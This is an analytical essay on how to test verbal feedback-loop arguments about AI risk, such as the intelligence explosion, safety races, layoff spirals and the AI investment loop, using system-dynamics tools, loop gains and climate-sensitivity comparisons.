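# When Verbal Feedback-Loop Arguments About AI Risk Hold Up

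## Feedback loops and the AI arguments built on them

In a feedback loop, a change in one thing affects other things, which in turn affect the first. Many arguments that AI is dangerous describe such a loop, most of them in words, without equations or measurements. Engineers and social scientists have long had tools for working out what a loop will do. Those tools can show where a verbal argument is sound and where it depends on an unstated quantity.

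The best-known of these arguments comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version that later writers quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The passage gives no figure for how much better each machine would be than the one before.

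Later writers have built arguments of the same shape about competition, jobs and institutions.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) credits the race argument to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In this argument, one company spends less on safety to develop AI faster, and its rivals fall in the expected ranking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the rivals then feel pressure to match the cut. This continues until every company invests less in safety than it would like and holds about the same place in the race as before.

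The most widely read version of the layoffs argument is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an investment research firm's essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies lay off white-collar workers and spend the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, sales fall, and the companies protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more people.

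*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the dependence argument: organisations that hand work to AI need still more AI to keep pace with the result, and lose the human skills they would need to take the work back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to whole states. It argues that a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, who then have less power to correct its course.

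Such stories can persuade people who have money at stake. CitriniResearch labelled its essay "a scenario, not a prediction". A few days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the essay may have helped cause that week's stock market dip. According to Fortune (2026), the investment firm Citadel replied with economic data and argued that the essay misunderstood macroeconomics and how quickly companies adopt technology.

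### The basic terms

A savings account illustrates most of the terms needed here. The balance is a *stock*, an accumulated quantity. The interest added each year is a *flow*, the rate at which a stock grows or shrinks. A bigger balance earns more interest, which makes the balance bigger still. This is a *reinforcing loop*, or positive feedback, in which a change leads to further change in the same direction.

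An extra $100 deposited at 5% earns $5 in the first year and, because the $5 stays in the account, $5.25 in the second. The loop's *gain* is the size of a change after one trip round the loop divided by its size at the start, which here is 5.25/5, or 1.05. If the government takes 40% of all interest, the owner keeps $3 in the first year and $3.09 in the second, and the gain drops to 1.03. The tax is an example of *damping*, which is anything that removes part of a change before it comes round again.

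A thermostat works the other way. When the room cools, the heating comes on, and when the room warms up, the heating goes off. This is a *balancing loop*, or negative feedback, because the loop counteracts the original change. Radiators take a while to heat up and cool down. This *delay*, the time between a cause and its effect on the next variable in the loop, lets the room get too warm before the correction takes effect. If the delay is long enough, the temperature swings up and down and may never settle.

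"Positive" feedback reinforces the original change and "negative" feedback counteracts it. Neither term means good or bad, but writers on AI often mix these meanings up. CitriniResearch calls its layoffs spiral "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", but a negative feedback loop acts as a brake. The essay describes a positive, or reinforcing, loop with bad consequences.

People usually draw a feedback loop as a *causal loop diagram*, in which arrows connect variables written as words. An arrow gets a plus if its two variables move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. The diagram for the savings account has two words and two plus arrows. It looks the same whether the interest rate is 0.5% or 50%. Most problems with verbal loop arguments start because they also leave out how strong the loop is.

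### Where the tools come from

Control engineers worked out much of this for servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to correct their own errors. One of them, Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a servomechanism during the Second World War to steady the radar antennae on naval ships. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school and, in a memo that year, proposed combining feedback control theory with computer simulation and applying both to human organisations (Lane and Sterman, 2019, *Jay W. Forrester*).

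Forrester's first case was the appliance division of General Electric, where production, inventories, headcount and profits fluctuated widely. He modelled the managers along the supply chain, from shops back to factories, each responding sensibly to the information close at hand, and traced the swings to how their decisions interacted rather than to outside events. The AI race and the layoffs spiral have the same structure, in which sensible local decisions add up to a result that no one wanted. The difference is that Forrester wrote the decisions down as a model and ran it. He set out the method in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. It became known as *system dynamics* in the late 1960s, shortly before he and others applied it to the whole planet in models including World3.

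### Four claims inside one story

An argument from a reinforcing loop makes four claims, often without saying so:

1. Each link exists. A change in one variable really does move the next one in the stated direction.
2. The loop amplifies. The change comes back in the same direction, so the total effect is larger than the push that started it.
3. It amplifies enough to run away. Growth then continues without further outside pushes, until something outside the loop stops it.
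4. It does this soon enough, and goes far enough, to cause the harm in question.

A plausible story about a feedback loop is evidence that its causal links exist, but it is little evidence of how the loop will behave, because the same story fits loops that behave in very different ways.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's argument as a chain of machines, each of which designs a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. The argument depends on the assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns could make this thesis false. For example, a 10% improvement might lead to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

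Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the fifth machine is about 1.2 times as good as the original designers, and no later machine exceeds 1.22 times. If every improvement is 10%, the fifth machine is 1.6 times as good, and if the improvements double each time, it is 8.6 times as good. In all three cases each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would. Even the halving case amplifies the initial 10% gain, but the total gain levels off at about 21%.

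Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that fairly small differences in design ability between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to enormous differences in what they design. This argument does address how strong the feedback is, but only for a single step, from designer to design, and the thesis has to hold for many steps in a row.

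In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) focuses on how strong the feedback would be, asking what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He sketches three futures: an "intelligence fizzle" if the gain is below one, a "combustion" if it is slightly above one, and an "explosion" if it is far above one. Supporters and critics of Good's argument can agree on every link and still expect different futures if they disagree about the gain.

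How fast a feedback loop runs away is a separate question from whether it does, and the speed affects whether people have time to act. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to watch it climb and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If all of them had come out at once, with the same multiplication factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, leaving people no time to act.

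Chalmers's reconstruction of the argument first concludes that superintelligence will follow, without saying when. To add "soon after", he needs an extra premise, that the machines will run on much faster hardware than human brains. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He was wrong about the timing, but that is hardly evidence against the loop. Chalmers also points out that the loop may not go far enough, because runaway growth in one ability, such as programming, produces the abilities people worry about only if the two increase together.

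The other arguments can be divided into the same parts. The race argument now has behavioural evidence on its links. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were lagging chose the option "Unsafe" more often, and participants also reacted to what their opponent had just done. So people do respond to rivals in the way the argument needs, at least in a game. The argument also depends on whether one side's cut in safety provokes a smaller or a larger cut from the other, which is still an open question. How far the cuts would go is also open. In the worst case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they stop at the point where winning the race is barely worth anything to the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts more weight on time, since a race between the United States and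 China would probably leave the world less time to learn how to keep such systems under control.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how layoffs reduce sales. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages, while its competitors bear most of the lost customer spending. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them jointly, even when they all foresee the outcome. This result holds, but the firms in the model choose only once, so it does not describe a spiral. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms can settle at too high a level of automation, twice the best joint level in one illustrative case. If all tasks are equally easy to automate, they replace all their workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that, in the past, new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs that machines took. This is a balancing loop that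 a spiral of layoffs would have to outweigh.

Jedlička (2026) raises this type of objection to the argument about dependence in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that *Gradual Disempowerment* uses feedback only where it makes the risk worse and leaves out the negative feedback that would hold the process back, such as organised opposition. This seems a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. They reply that these checks can backfire. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. The two sides largely agree that balancing loops exist, but disagree about how strong they will remain once AI does most of the work, and a more detailed story from either side is unlikely to settle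 that.

The test for a loop argument follows from the four claims. The first step is to write the story as a loop of measurable variables, and the second is to ask whether the gain is large enough for runaway. Researchers have tried to estimate this gain from data for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the modern version of Good's argument. The next steps are to look for whatever slows the loop, with layoffs as the worked example, and then to examine the delays, which matter most for whether human oversight can respond in time. Races need separate treatment because the loop's strength depends on how each rival reacts to the other. The remaining question is which kind of evidence to trust: experiments that run a loop with real participants, models that contain only the directions of influence, or models with numbers, whose forecasts people can compare with later events.

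## Writing the argument out as a loop that can be checked

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a loop. More computing power leads to better models, better models bring in customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". If this is right, AI's commercial success speeds up the arrival of more capable AI.

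In this form the loop is hard to check. "Better models" and "more revenue" are changes rather than quantities, and the description gives no amount for any link. Five steps turn such a story into something that data could contradict:

1. Name each variable as a quantity that can rise or fall, and give it a unit. "More revenue" becomes revenue, in dollars per quarter.
2. Mark which variables are stocks and which are flows. Only a stock would still have a size if time stopped.
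3. Mark each link plus or minus by asking what an increase in the cause does to the effect, compared with no increase.
4. Follow the arrows back to the start and count the minus signs. An even number (or none) makes a reinforcing loop, and an odd number makes a balancing loop.
5. Search for links that the prose left out, especially anything else that fills or drains a stock.

Writing down the units exposes missing steps. Revenue is measured in dollars and computing power in gigawatts, the electrical power that the data centres draw. An arrow from one to the other depends on a price, which can change and which Friar's version leaves out.

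### What a plus sign means

Many people use the shorter "same direction" or "opposite direction" rule for the third step. George Richardson uses a simple epidemic diagram in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* to show that this rule gives false results.

The diagram has three variables: people who can still catch the disease, new infections per week, and people who are sick. For simplicity, nobody recovers. Under the short rule, the arrow from new infections to sick people means that the two move in the same direction. Suppose 100 people are sick at the start, and the next four weeks bring 50, 80, 40 and 10 new infections, so the number of sick people rises to 150, 230, 270 and then 280. New infections fell in the third and fourth weeks, but the number of sick people kept rising. The rule also fails for the arrow from new infections to people who can still catch the disease, because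 their number keeps falling whether new infections per week rise or fall.

The rule fails because new infections are a flow and the number of sick people is a stock. Reducing new infections slows the growth of that number but does not by itself lower it, just as turning down a tap makes a bath fill more slowly without lowering the water.

This error can occur in every loop that contains a stock. A stock changes only through its flows, so the loop must include an arrow from a flow to a stock, and that arrow means "adds to" or "subtracts from". Richardson argues that every fully drawn loop has at least one stock. Without a stock to carry the effect from one moment to the next, each variable would depend on its own value at the same instant.

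The comparison in the third step avoids the error. The arrow gets a plus because having 40 new infections in the third week instead of 80 means 40 fewer sick people than there would have been, even though there are more than the week before.

This wording is correct but hard to learn. Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, reports that business students strongly preferred the short rule. When a rise in one variable made another fall less than it otherwise would have, most of them thought the link was negative. Warren, in *Attacking the Communications Challenge for System Dynamics*, found that "lower than it would have been" mystified newcomers, who could see that a firm's customers were still increasing after it cut its marketing. Richardson thinks the careful wording hides the real issue, that one variable is a stock and the other a flow, and recommends drawing boxes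 around the stocks.

### How well people reason about stocks

Educated people make this mistake even when there is no loop. In an experiment by Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), graduate students at an elite university saw graphs of water running into and out of a bathtub, and fewer than half correctly sketched the resulting water level.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tried to find out why. They gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all (96%) could say when the most people entered, but only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and only 31% could say when the fewest were.

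Answering either question takes no more than comparing two areas by eye. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest in minute 13, where the two lines cross. Yet 29% of the students chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock has the same shape as its flow.

Further experiments ruled out most of the simple explanations for these errors. Students did no better when the data came in a table or a written list instead of a graph, or when the problem was about a bathtub instead of a store. In another version, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as all their answers were right, which saved them most of an hour. On the first try, 16% correctly said when the store was fullest. The most telling result came from a task with constant flows, in which ten people a minute enter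 an empty store and five leave. When 37 undergraduates were asked how many people were inside after each minute, 18 got it wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

The participants were all students, not forecasters or AI researchers. But most arguments about AI involve several stocks, delays and feedback, which makes them much harder than the department store problem. The heuristic happens to work when a flow grows exponentially, because the stock it fills ends up growing at the same rate. People who use it to reason about AI may therefore notice no mistake during a boom, and go wrong when growth slows.

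### The AI investment loop, redrawn

Applying the five steps to Friar's loop gives the variables below. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and AI companies charge for them.

| Variable | Unit | Kind | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in operation | gigawatts | stock | new data centres add to it, retired chips subtract |
| Model capability | score on a fixed set of tests | stock | research adds to it |
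| Paid use | tokens per quarter | flow | capability, price and available computing power |
| Revenue | dollars per quarter | flow | paid use times price |
| Cash | dollars | stock | revenue, borrowing and share sales add to it, spending subtracts |
| Spending on new computing power | dollars per quarter | flow | cash and plans for growth |

Every arrow in the main loop is a plus, so the loop is reinforcing, as Friar says. The table also shows a small balancing loop that is missing from the slogan. More cash allows more spending, which leaves less cash.

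If computing power is treated as a stock, a slump in investment can slow its growth without shrinking it. Friar gives OpenAI's computing power as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, so the company added about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. If it added half as much the next year and retired nothing, it would still have a third more computing power than before. The total would shrink only if investment fell so far that retirements exceeded new building.

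Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that today's data centres could outlast the companies paying for them, as fibre-optic cables did after the dotcom crash. But the legend of his causal loop diagram uses the short rule for plus arrows. Read literally, that rule means the infrastructure left behind shrinks when building slows, which contradicts his argument. Chips also lose value faster than cables, so the comparison with fibre may be too generous.

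### Where the money comes from

The link from computing power to revenue looks strong. Friar reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt in all three years. However, these figures would look the same if OpenAI had used the extra chips to serve more customers. Friar also believes that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. This is a second route from computing power to revenue that does not require better models. A company could repeat this loop many times and grow enormously without making its AI more capable.

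The link from revenue back to computing power is weaker than the slogan implies. Goswami estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure over 2024 and 2025, and earned about $35 billion in AI revenue. All of that revenue would have covered only about 6% of the infrastructure cost. Most of the rest came from their other businesses, such as advertising and software.

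By late 2026, those businesses no longer brought in enough cash to cover capital spending at three of the four companies. The four companies made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, was about minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta that quarter (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Some of Alphabet's shortfall had causes other than capital spending, including a $5.2 billion payment of European Union fines.

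Anthropic, which sells mainly AI, comes closer to the slogan. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue reached $17.0 billion that quarter, up 47% from the quarter before, while its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. Those expenses include rented computing power, so customers paid for nearly all of what the company was using. But its revenue is small compared with its planned expansion. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, most of which must have come from investors and lenders, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only about $33 billion before costs.

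OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) also gives a fuller account of the company's own loop, listing private capital and commercial partnerships alongside revenue as sources of funding. Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. In 2025 Nvidia committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's sales to OpenAI then look like customer demand, although Nvidia supplied part of the money.

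Outside money can make a weak loop look strong. Suppose a company has $2 billion a year left over from its AI sales, borrows $18 billion, and spends all $20 billion on chips. If its surplus then doubles and it borrows the same amount again, its spending rises by only 10%. If lenders respond to the growth by doubling their loans too, its spending doubles. Borrowing is then part of the loop, and the loop's strength depends mostly on how lenders react to growth. Loans based on general confidence in AI, rather than on the company's growth, would still be outside the loop. Warren complains that causal loop diagrams commonly ignore such outside flows, even though these can overwhelm the loop.

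Investors do seem to react to more than growth. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day after its results, although its cloud revenue had doubled, and 王 gives the negative cash flow as one of several reasons. But the four companies have hardly changed their spending plans since July, so those plans don't yet show any restraint from investors.

### Links that the slogan leaves out

Prices weaken the loop in two places. Better and more efficient models let companies charge less, which attracts more use but brings in less money per use. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, so customers would have to use it five times as much for its revenue to stay the same. At Anthropic this effect has been modest so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

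The price of computing power also affects the loop. It has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. When many companies want chips at once, each dollar buys fewer of them, which slows the loop at first. Todd points out that higher prices also encourage investment in data centres, so a shortage could eventually strengthen the loop.

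It also takes time to turn money into computing power. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

With these links, the loop supports a smaller claim than Friar's. Extra computing power brings in revenue that a company would not otherwise have had, and some of that revenue pays for more computing power. How much more it pays for depends mainly on the revenue from an extra gigawatt, the share left after costs and the price of the next gigawatt, which people can measure or estimate. Whether the models improve also depends on the share of new computing power that goes to research.

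OpenAI's figures imply revenue of about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. A company with that revenue and margin would have roughly $1.5 billion a year left over for each gigawatt. Assuming a new gigawatt costs $40 billion to build, that surplus would pay for about 0.04 gigawatts, so the company's computing power would grow by about 4% a year without outside funding. Renting would let the surplus fund more computing power at first, because it spreads the cost over many years. But OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and this loop could account for very little of that growth.

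## Testing whether the loop amplifies enough to run away

A reinforcing loop amplifies any initial change, but the total change may still be finite. Suppose a company receives an extra $100 million and, after one trip round the loop, this brings in another $50 million, so the gain is 0.5. The $50 million then brings in $25 million, the $25 million brings in $12.5 million, and so on. Because each amount is half the previous one, the total never passes $200 million.

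In general, a push of size D in a loop with gain g adds up to

T = D + gD + g²D + g³D + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so T = D + gT, which gives T = D/(1−g). The formula holds only when g is below 1. If g is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the original push, and if g is above 1, each round adds more than the last. In both cases the total grows without limit.

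For a push of size 1, the totals are:

| Gain | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | no limit |

So a reinforcing loop need not run away. Chalmers's machines, each improving half as much as the last, roughly match the first row. An initial gain of 10% grows to about 20% and then stops. But a loop that stops at ten times the initial change can still do great harm, so an argument can fail this test and still describe a serious risk.

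The early rounds don't reliably show whether a loop will level off or run away. After three rounds, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has multiplied the initial push by 3.4, and one with a gain of 1.1 has multiplied it by 4.6. With noisy data and other influences, someone watching a real spiral could easily confuse the two. The test also doesn't show how long a round takes or whether delays make the loop oscillate.

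### Stocks that drain as they fill

The formula fits a push that the loop uses up each round, such as money that a company spends. It gives the wrong answer for a stock that stays in place. A $100 deposit in the savings account earns interest every year the account exists, because the original $100 is still there, but using the 5% interest rate as the gain in the formula would limit the total interest to $5.26.

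For a stock, the right comparison is between what it adds and what it loses. If a stock S grows at rate a and drains at rate d, then

dS/dt = aS − dS = (a − d)S

and it grows only if a/d is above 1. This ratio has a simple meaning. At drain rate d, each unit lasts 1/d years on average, and in each of those years it brings in a new units. So a/d is the number of new units that each one brings in over its lifetime.

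In an epidemic, this is the reproduction number. If a sick person infects 0.3 people a day and stays infectious for five days, the number is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. If people halve their contacts, it drops to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. If ten travellers then bring in the disease, there are 10/(1−0.75) = 40 cases in total, including the travellers. The two tests agree as long as one round of the loop is one lifetime.

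The AI investment loop needs the version of the test for stocks. The company imagined earlier has $1.5 billion a year left over for each $40 billion gigawatt. Suppose a gigawatt lasts eight years on average, and the company's costs already include $5 billion a year per gigawatt to replace what wears out. The company then has $6.5 billion a year per gigawatt to spend on new and replacement capacity, so a is about 0.16, d is 0.125, and a/d is 1.3. This loop does run away, in the sense that it keeps growing without outside money, but only by about 4% a year. If revenue per gigawatt fell by 15%, the ratio would drop to 1 and the growth would stop.

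It is easy for a critic to compare 0.16 with 1 and wrongly dismiss the loop, or for a supporter to overestimate it by seeing that every gigawatt earns money for more gigawatts but forgetting that old capacity wears out.

Some writers also use "gain" for the total effect, 1/(1−g), rather than the effect of one round. A gain above one then means only that the loop amplifies, which is true of every reinforcing loop. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses the word this way and calls the effect of one round the "feedback factor". It reports that a 1984 paper by James Hansen and colleagues swapped the two terms, and that much of climate science followed. A reply to Roe and Baker, *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009), calls the effect of one round the "feedback gain". For the same climate, the "gain" is about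 2.9 in Roe and Baker's paper and 0.65 in the reply.

### Strong amplification without runaway

The Earth's climate is a well-studied case of a loop that amplifies strongly but still settles. If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. The textbook chapter *Feedback*, from UW Pressbooks, puts the combined gain at about 0.6. Each degree of warming therefore leads to another 0.6 degrees, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original warming, or 3°C. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, uses the same series to explain how the Earth can have many positive feedbacks without runaway warming.

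When several loops act on the same quantity, their gains add up, but the amplification grows faster than the total gain. One loop with a gain of 0.4 multiplies the warming by 1.67, and two such loops multiply it by 5. A third loop with a gain of only 0.2 brings the sum to 1, and the temperature no longer settles. So when an argument lists several AI feedback loops, loops that are harmless one at a time could run away together. The gains add up only if the loops feed the same quantity, and a list in prose rarely makes clear whether they do.

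Balancing loops enter the sum as negative numbers. As the planet warms, the layers of air that radiate heat to space warm faster than the ground, which lets more heat escape. This feedback has a gain of about −0.16. Leaving out a small balancing loop causes a large error when the total gain is already high. Without this one, the total gain would be 0.76 instead of 0.6, and the expected warming would be about 5°C instead of 3°C.

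### Why a gain near 1 makes forecasting hard

Roe and Baker wanted to explain why decades of research had not ruled out very large warming. They started from a gain of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of climate models at the time. That gain leads to 3.4°C of warming. The warming is 2.5°C if the true gain is one standard deviation lower and 5.5°C if it is one standard deviation higher. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.0°C and 13°C. Because overshooting 0.65 changes the warming much more than undershooting it by the same amount, symmetric uncertainty about the gain produces a forecast with a long tail of large outcomes.

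A small error in the gain g changes the total effect, 1/(1−g), by about 1/(1−g)² times the error. That multiplier is 4 at a gain of 0.5 and 100 at a gain of 0.9. If someone estimated the gain of an AI loop at 0.9, give or take 0.1, the forecast would have to range from a fivefold effect to runaway.

Roe and Baker also concluded, more pessimistically, that narrowing the uncertainty about the feedbacks would do little to narrow the forecast. Hannart and colleagues accept that errors are amplified but reject this conclusion. Roe and Baker had looked at the probability of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C, which stays at 18–20% whether the standard deviation of the gain is 0.10 or 0.20. Hannart and colleagues point out that the probability of landing in a fixed range is a bad measure of uncertainty, because it rises, levels off and then falls as a forecast gets vaguer. Roe and Baker had looked at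 it where it levels off. By ordinary measures such as the standard deviation, halving the uncertainty about the gain roughly halves the uncertainty about the warming.

Later work favours Hannart and colleagues. In *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), a chapter of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues report that scientists had roughly halved the uncertainty about cloud feedback since the panel's previous assessment. They give a very likely range of 2–5°C for climate sensitivity, though they could not rule out more than 5°C. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) used evidence from past climates to narrow the 90% range to 2.1–4.0°C. The long tail was a good reason to measure climate feedbacks better, and it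 should be a good reason to measure AI loops with a gain near 1 better too.

### Three kinds of growth that feed on themselves

The test for stocks assumes that each unit adds the same amount however large the stock is. This may be wrong for research, where early discoveries can make later ones harder or easier. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S could be the quality of AI software that does its own research. The number β measures *diminishing returns*, or how fast progress gets harder as it accumulates. The growth rate of S, as a share of S, is S^(−β), which falls as S rises if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is negative.

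Starting from S = 1, the solution is (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β is zero:

| Time | β = 0.2 | β = 0 | β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. When β is 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. When β is 0, every doubling takes the same time. When β is −0.2, the first doubling takes 0.65 units of time and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Because this ratio is below 1, the 1/(1−g) formula gives a finite sum, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 units of time.

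"It feeds on itself" describes all three columns, because in each of them S grows by more as it gets larger. The same is true for any β below 1. At exactly 1, S grows by a constant amount, and above 1 its growth slows down. The phrase therefore fits both a future in which AI progress gradually slows relative to its level and one in which it outpaces every human institution within a few doublings. At time 1 the three levels are within about 25% of one another, so a short record of progress will not distinguish them. Researchers have tried to estimate β for AI research from longer records.

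No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true at some point before it reaches infinity. The infinite result doesn't show when or why that happens.

### The gain can change while the loop runs

In a famous example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted an equation of the kind above to 24 estimates of past population. The best fit had a β of about −1, so the growth rate doubled whenever the population doubled. One explanation is that more people invent more things, which allow the Earth to support more people.

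The equation worked well for some time. In 1994, about halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the forecast. But people had been having smaller families since the 1960s, and the growth rate was already falling. In 2026 the population is a little over 8 billion. The equation did not fit the distant past either. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth was exponential until around 1700, when it entered the faster regime. So β changed once before the forecast and again after it.

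A gain measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another, even when the physics is the same. Reconstructions of the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago, had suggested that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 4.8°C of warming. Cooper and colleagues found that the feedbacks were stronger then than they are now, because smaller ice sheets and different vegetation changed where the oceans warmed, which changed the clouds above them. After they corrected for this, and for a similar effect in the last ice age, their best estimate was 2.8°C.

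The gain can also cross 1 because of the loop's own growth. With β = 0.2 and a drain of 0.5 added to the equation, a/d starts at 2 and S grows. But growth gets harder as S rises, and when S reaches 32 the ratio has fallen to 1 and S stops growing. With β = −0.2 and a drain of 1.1, growth gets easier as S rises. S shrinks if it starts at 1 but runs away if it starts at 2, because above about 1.6 the stock adds more than it loses. In this case, a loop could look harmless for years until an outside push, such as a burst of investment, carried it past the threshold.

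*Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (Zaliapin and Ghil, 2010) describes a climate model in which the gain rises above 1 and later falls back below it. The model has two stable states, one like the present climate and one with the Earth frozen over, and an unstable state about 10°C colder than today. If the planet cools past the unstable state, spreading ice reflects more sunlight and causes further cooling, until ice covers so much of the planet that extra cooling hardly changes how much sunlight the planet reflects. The gain is then below 1 again, and the temperature settles.

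Zaliapin and Ghil argued that Roe and Baker's formula breaks down near a gain of 1, where it gives an enormous response to a small push only because it treats the gain as constant. If the gain changes with temperature, the response stays finite. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, replied that this algebra is correct but makes little difference to real forecasts, because in published climate models the gain changes with temperature far too little to remove the long tail, and in some models the change makes the tail longer. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker’s comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity”*, answered that the long tail still depends on assuming a constant gain and symmetric errors.

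Roe and Baker seem to be right about the forecasts, since the gain they were discussing was about 0.65 and the formula matched the spread of the model results well. Zaliapin and Ghil are right about what happens at a gain of 1. A later post on RealClimate describes this as a kind of tipping point, beyond which the temperature may run away or change only slightly. A gain above 1 therefore shows that the present state will not last, but predicting where the system ends up requires a model of how the gain changes as the system moves away from that state.

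A reader who meets the word "spiral" or "runaway" in an argument about AI can ask:

- How much comes back after one round, for each unit that goes in? If the author gives only directions, the argument supports amplification at most.
- Does the loop use up the quantity each round, or does the quantity stay? If it stays, how fast does it drain?
- If the author quotes a gain or a multiplier, is it for one round or for the total?
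- How wrong could the estimate be, and does the range of error include 1?
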